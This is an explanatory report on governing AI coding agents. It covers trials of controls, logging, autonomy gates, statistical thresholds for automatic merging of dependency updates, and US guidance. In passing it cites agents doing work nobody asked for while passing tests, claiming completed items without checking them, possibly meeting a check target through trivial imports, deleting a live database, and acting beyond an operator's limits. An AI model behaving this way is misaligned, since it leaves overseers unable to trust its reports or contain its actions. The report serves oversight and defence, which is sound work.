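Even a very large study would provide almost no evidence about whether these controls prevent disasters. If one change in 10,000 destroyed a database and the controls halved that rate, the study would need about 470,000 changes in each group to detect the difference, even if all the changes were independent. Planting test cases is a much easier way to check whether a monitor would stop a command that destroys a database.

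If the company introduces templates and monitoring on the same day, it can measure only their combined effect. To separate their effects, it could give half of the teams in each group a template first and the other half monitoring first, then add the missing control two months later. This would take more teams, but it could show which of the two is worth paying for.

### When better logging looks like more failures

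Controls that reduce failures can still raise the recorded failure rate, because better logs help teams notice more of the failures that remain. Suppose the true failure rate falls from 5% to 4%, while the share of failures that teams notice and record rises from 60% to 90%. The recorded rate then rises from 3% (0.60 × 5%) to 3.6% (0.90 × 4%), and the company could wrongly conclude that the controls made things worse.

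To avoid this, the company has to count failures the same way in every team from the first day. It could collect telemetry everywhere but let only the teams whose turn has come see it and act on it. It would need to agree in advance that somebody will respond to the most serious alerts in every team, because it would be wrong to let an agent delete a live database for the sake of an experiment. Responding to those alerts would slightly reduce the difference between the two groups.

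A simpler option is to count only failures that people notice without the new logs, such as outages and customer complaints. These failures matter most, but there are fewer of them, so the study would have to be larger. The company could also have engineers inspect a random sample of changes from both arms without telling them which teams had the controls. That would find silent faults like the altered invoice test, but it would take a lot of the engineers' time.

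The number of changes can also mislead. If agents follow a template that splits their work into smaller pull requests, a team might go from five failures in 100 changes to five in 200. Its change failure rate would halve, but its customers would have as many problems as before. The company should therefore also compare failures per team per month, relative to the amount of work each team finished.

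## Must the controls be in place before agents are scaled up?

Nobody seems to have run a trial measuring how much the controls reduce failures, so companies have to choose an order without that evidence. Some people want the controls in place before agents are widely used, while others want engineers to experiment freely first and then base standards on what works. Staged growth is a compromise in which the company gives agents more freedom only after it has evidence from the previous stage.

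### The case for controls first

Khan and Kumar argue that a company can't reconstruct evidence it failed to record at the time. Nineteen of their 45 sessions lasted more than 24 hours, so a tool that looked back only one day would have missed part of them. A tool that reloaded at most 2 MiB of each transcript after a restart would have lost 48.1% of the data.

If a company starts labelling agents' changes only after it adopts a template, it has no baseline, so it can't tell whether the template reduced the agents' failures.

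Habits are also hard to reverse. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords and keys. An engineer can move one script to a separate account in an afternoon. After a year, the company may have hundreds of such scripts, some written by people who have left, and nobody will know which ones would stop working without those keys.

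Khan and Kumar's study is itself a counterexample to the strictest version of their argument. They built their tamper-evident record afterwards, from transcripts that happened to be on Khan's workstation. The transcripts had to exist, but the analysis could wait. (A record built later can't show whether somebody had already altered the transcripts, however.)

### The case for experiment first

In *The Agent Coding Maturity Curve*, a post on Salesforce's engineering blog, Pack argues that organisations have to explore before they can standardise. He accepts that exploration is messy. Newcomers struggle to tell useful skills from clever-looking ones, and he thinks untested skills probably do more harm than good. But a company that writes its standards before anyone has used the tools has to guess which methods work.

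Early rules may also address the wrong failures. Salesforce found that AI tools made code review harder because reviewers had far more code to read and subtler bugs to find, so it built a tool that does a first pass of each review. Rules written before the rollout would probably have focused on what agents could access and not covered review. Spotify similarly added its judge after agents had passed the tests while doing work nobody had asked for.

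Salesforce gives inconsistent advice on whether controls must come before scaling. In May 2026 it told companies to have observable workflows before they scale, but elsewhere it tells them to "build even as you deploy new tools". Both can make sense, depending on how many engineers use the agents. Twenty engineers can tell each other what went wrong, and Salesforce says manual oversight works for small pilots but breaks down when every engineer uses a variety of AI tools.

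Pack argues for experimenting before setting standards. This is compatible with logging from the start, because a content-free log doesn't stop anyone from trying a new method. The argument does conflict with compulsory templates, approvals and restrictions, which can prevent people from experimenting.

### Salesforce's nine-stage curve

Pack describes how developers move from a first demo to agents that finish work unattended:

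| Stage | What developers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool euphoria | Judge the agent by its best results | Fast code is not the same as a safe change |
| 2. Everything becomes code | Automate checklists, investigations and one-off analyses | Some problems need judgement or clearer requirements instead |
| 3. Skills proliferation | Write and share their own skills and scripts | Nobody knows which ones work |
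| 4. Reliability reckoning | Discover sloppy code, weak tests and missing context | Trust requires evidence |
| 5. Standardised tooling and workflows | Test skills and keep the proven ones | Shared foundations make results repeatable |
| 6. Agent team orchestration | Run many agents in parallel, with separate roles | Coordination matters more than one clever session |
| 7. Manager of agent managers | Supervise the teams from a command centre | Managing parallel work needs its own system |
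| 8. Scheduled and event-driven coding | Let a schedule or event start an agent, which pauses for review before going further | Triggered work has to be visible and easy to stop |
| 9. Trusted automation and autonomy | Let the agent finish the change before a person reviews it | Safety matters more than how much the agent does alone |

Pack wants agents to back up their work with evidence at every step, such as test results, relevant log lines and reasons for anything unfinished. He then wants a separate validator to challenge that evidence. He has used this approach with up to 20 agents building 40 features in parallel.

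The curve is based on Pack's own experience, data he observed but doesn't publish, and conversations with nearly 100 developers. It has no numerical thresholds, so a team can't use it to decide how many good runs justify a move from stage 8 to stage 9. It also describes the order in which people learned things, which isn't evidence that companies have more failures if they skip a stage.

Skipping stages is also easy. The owner of the nightly test-fixer needed only a short script to make it start on a schedule and finish its changes before anyone reviews them. The timing of that review puts it at stage 9.

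### Soei's autonomy levels

Khan and Kumar propose explicit gates between levels of autonomy. An agent qualifies for a level separately in each class of task, so it could merge documentation fixes unattended while a person still approves its database changes.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | Apply every change | None |
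| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approve its work | A record of which edits succeeded, with unchecked work reported at hand-back |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Review unverified or contradicted claims | Every claim verified or flagged, few unchecked hand-backs, no leaked secrets |
| L3 | Run sessions and sub-agents that build on each other | Audit samples | Exact file versions for every hand-off, and at least 95% of completion claims verified |
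| L4 | Merge and deploy within a policy | Set the policy and review audits | A signed record of each change's origin, results checked against known answers, and automatic loss of the level if results worsen |

An agent loses its level if a metric crosses its threshold, either in production or when the company replays old tasks. For example, it would lose its level if a model upgrade led to more unchecked hand-backs.

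The starting figures come from only one developer's data. Khan's agent had checked 42.2% of the to-do items it completed after an edit. The 95% target is a judgement, and Khan and Kumar call their targets proposals. Nobody has shown that agents that check more than 95% of these items cause fewer failures than agents that check 85%.

To reach the target in those sessions, the agent would have needed checks for 306 of the 322 items. It could have done this by importing a module after each one, because an import counts as a check. The software also mislabels some work. If its error rates for whole episodes also applied to to-do items, a score of 95% would mean that about 92.7% really had a check:

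0.95 × 29/30 + 0.05 × 5/30 ≈ 0.927

Soei can't yet operate most of these gates because the prototype doesn't record whether a check passed, and the software that would enforce the levels doesn't exist. Khan and Kumar place the prototype at L1. OpenAI did something similar in practice when it paused its long-running model and later restored limited access, but it didn't publish thresholds either.

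### From full review to automatic merging

Suppose a company has an agent that updates the third-party libraries its services depend on. About 25 new library releases each week lead to 60 pull requests, because several services often use the same library. The agent changes the version number, repairs any code that breaks and runs the tests, and an engineer reviews the result.

The company now wants to merge these updates automatically, starting with minor releases of libraries it already uses. Automatic merging would be L4 for one class of task and would go beyond Pack's stage 9, where a person still accepts the finished work. A person still approves any new library, because language models often invent package names and, as Madatha notes, attackers publish malicious packages under those names. A person also reviews updates that alter stored data, since restoring the old version wouldn't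 undo the changes to the data.

**The record.** For every pull request, the company stores:

- the service, the library, and its old and new versions
- the session, the agent's own account, the full model name and the template version
- the commit on which the tests ran, and their result
- whether the software would have merged the update, decided before the reviewer sees it
- the reviewer's verdict and any fault found
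- any revert or incident in the next 14 days

Reviewers stop some faults before they reach production, so counting only production failures would make automatic merging look safer than it is. The company therefore counts a library release as a failure if the software would have merged any of its pull requests that had a real fault, whether a reviewer found the fault or it showed up later. It counts releases rather than pull requests because a broken release will probably break several services at once.

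Suppose it takes 20 minutes to review one release across all services, and an average of 10 hours to repair the damage from a bad one. Review then saves time overall only if it prevents a failure in more than one release in 30. The company sets a stricter failure bound of 1%, because average repair time is a poor guide to rare disasters. The 1% is still a judgement, but other people can check the reasoning.

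By the rule of three, the company needs 300 releases without a failure, which takes 12 weeks, plus two weeks to see how the last ones turn out. But a workflow with a true failure rate of 0.3% would have only a 41% chance of passing. A longer trial can allow a few failures and still support the same bound:

| Failures allowed | Releases needed | Weeks, before the final two-week wait | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.3% |
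|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 12 | 41% |
| 1 | 475 | 19 | 58% |
| 2 | 630 | 25 | 71% |
| 3 | 776 | 31 | 79% |

The company has to choose a row before the trial starts, because extending the trial after each failure raises the chance of approving a bad workflow above 5%.

The count also depends on reviewers paying attention. NIST warns that people who face too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. The company could test this by planting faulty updates where they can't reach production. If reviewers miss half of them, the recorded failure rate is probably too low.

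Each update starts as a canary release on a few servers. If it causes more errors than the old version, the deployment system restores the old version and alerts an engineer.

The company also needs a rule for withdrawing the agent's permission to merge. If an update causes an outage, data loss or a security incident, all updates return to full review that day. The same happens if a block of 100 releases has at least two smaller failures. If the true rate of these failures is 0.3%, about 4% of blocks would reach that threshold by chance, but at 3% about 80% would. Engineers keep reviewing a random tenth of merged updates to find faults that cause no visible incident.

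The count resets to zero if the company changes the model, gives the agent more permissions, weakens the tests, changes how the template edits or tests code, or adds another kind of library. Routine harness updates don't reset it, because some harnesses release several a week and the count would then never reach 300.

A vendor may release a new model before the 14-week trial of the old one has ended. The company could have the new model redo past updates with known outcomes, which would quickly reveal large problems. The company would still need a new trial to claim the 1% bound.

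Even a perfect trial provides almost no evidence about the risk of sabotage. Madatha lists several attacks on widely used packages, including xz-utils in 2024. A malicious release could pass every test in many services on the same day. Waiting a week before merging gives outsiders time to discover an attack. Urgent security fixes can't wait, so a person should review those immediately.

### What to set up early and what can wait

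Some controls cost little at the start and much more later. Others can't be good until the company has seen agents work.

| Control | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Basic logs, session identifiers and labels on agents' changes | Before wide use | The company can't recreate missing records |
| A separate account for each agent | Before wide use | Scripts soon depend on engineers' own keys |
| Narrow permissions and sandboxes | Before wide use | They limit damage even from failures nobody predicted |
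| Shared templates | After engineers have compared several methods | Good ones come from use |
| Alerts that wake somebody up | After a few weeks of ordinary sessions | The company needs to know the false-alarm rate |
| Thresholds for more autonomy | After the company has a baseline | Otherwise the numbers are guesses |

Agent identity is a less familiar control than logging. FedScoop's opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a log may show an employee's account opening a system without showing whether the employee or her agent did it. NIST says existing standards can already give agents separate identities and short-lived, narrow credentials, but admits that a central register of agents is hard to keep when the agents run on engineers' own computers.

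A company can write its alerts on the first day and log when each would have fired, without interrupting anyone. It could then check a sample of those logs and switch on only the useful alerts. If it allowed no use of agents until it had a mature template, nobody would gain the experience needed to write one.

### When usage figures become targets

A company that logs sessions and tokens can easily rank its engineers by them. Salesforce warns that even ordinary measures such as lines of code and commit frequency can make AI seem to improve efficiency when it is creating new problems.

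At the company that He and colleagues followed, human review became less common after the chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests. The study can't show that the target caused the decline, but engineers under pressure to merge more had little reason to spend longer on review.

Ranking people by their use of AI would probably be worse, because token counts include wasted work as well as useful work. An agent that tries forty times to repair a test uses far more tokens than one that succeeds immediately. An engineer could climb the ranking by leaving agents running overnight on tasks nobody needs. The company would also lose its baseline, since it could no longer tell whether higher token use meant more work.

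Punishing engineers for failures could do as much damage by encouraging them to move risky work to personal accounts. In the library example, a bonus for reaching automatic merging would reward reviewers for not recording faults. Before it collects any records, the company should therefore promise to keep individual usage figures out of performance reviews, because engineers are less likely to believe such a promise after it has ranked them.

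### What official guidance asks for

In the United States, official guidance on agents is recent and mostly voluntary. On 17 February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which its web page describes as a programme of industry-led standards and open protocols meant to help agents work securely and with each other. In an accompanying request for information, which imposed no requirements, NIST asked the public how companies should audit agents' activity, keep their actions traceable and supervise them, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

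Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* claims that the initiative turns agent risk into a compliance obligation. That seems too strong, because the article expects the guidelines to be voluntary, though it also expects them to become standard practice.

NIST's work on identity is more specific. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. NIST then published ten design principles on 27 October. According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal access that the organisation can revoke. People should intervene when the stakes are higher, and the agent's actions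 should be recorded in a tamper-evident form. NIST concedes that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued the guidance closest to "controls first" on 16 October. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, including watching for unexpected activity and confirming that a problem is contained before agents resume work. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should assess the risks before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and start only when their leaders are satisfied. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks, but companies that deploy agents can use them too.

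They also define a "control incident" as a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits. This excludes harm caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions. The company with the library updates shouldn't use this definition to count failures, because its customers would suffer whether or not an attacker was the main cause.

In May, CISA and partner agencies in four other countries published joint guidance on adopting agents. TechInformed lists accountability among the guidance's five areas of risk. Official advice on monitoring is less developed. In March, NIST (2026) reported both gaps in how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment and repeated calls for more guidance.

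Khan and Kumar cite the EU AI Act's articles on automatic event logs and human oversight. These articles are legally binding but apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent that updates libraries for an online shop probably isn't one.
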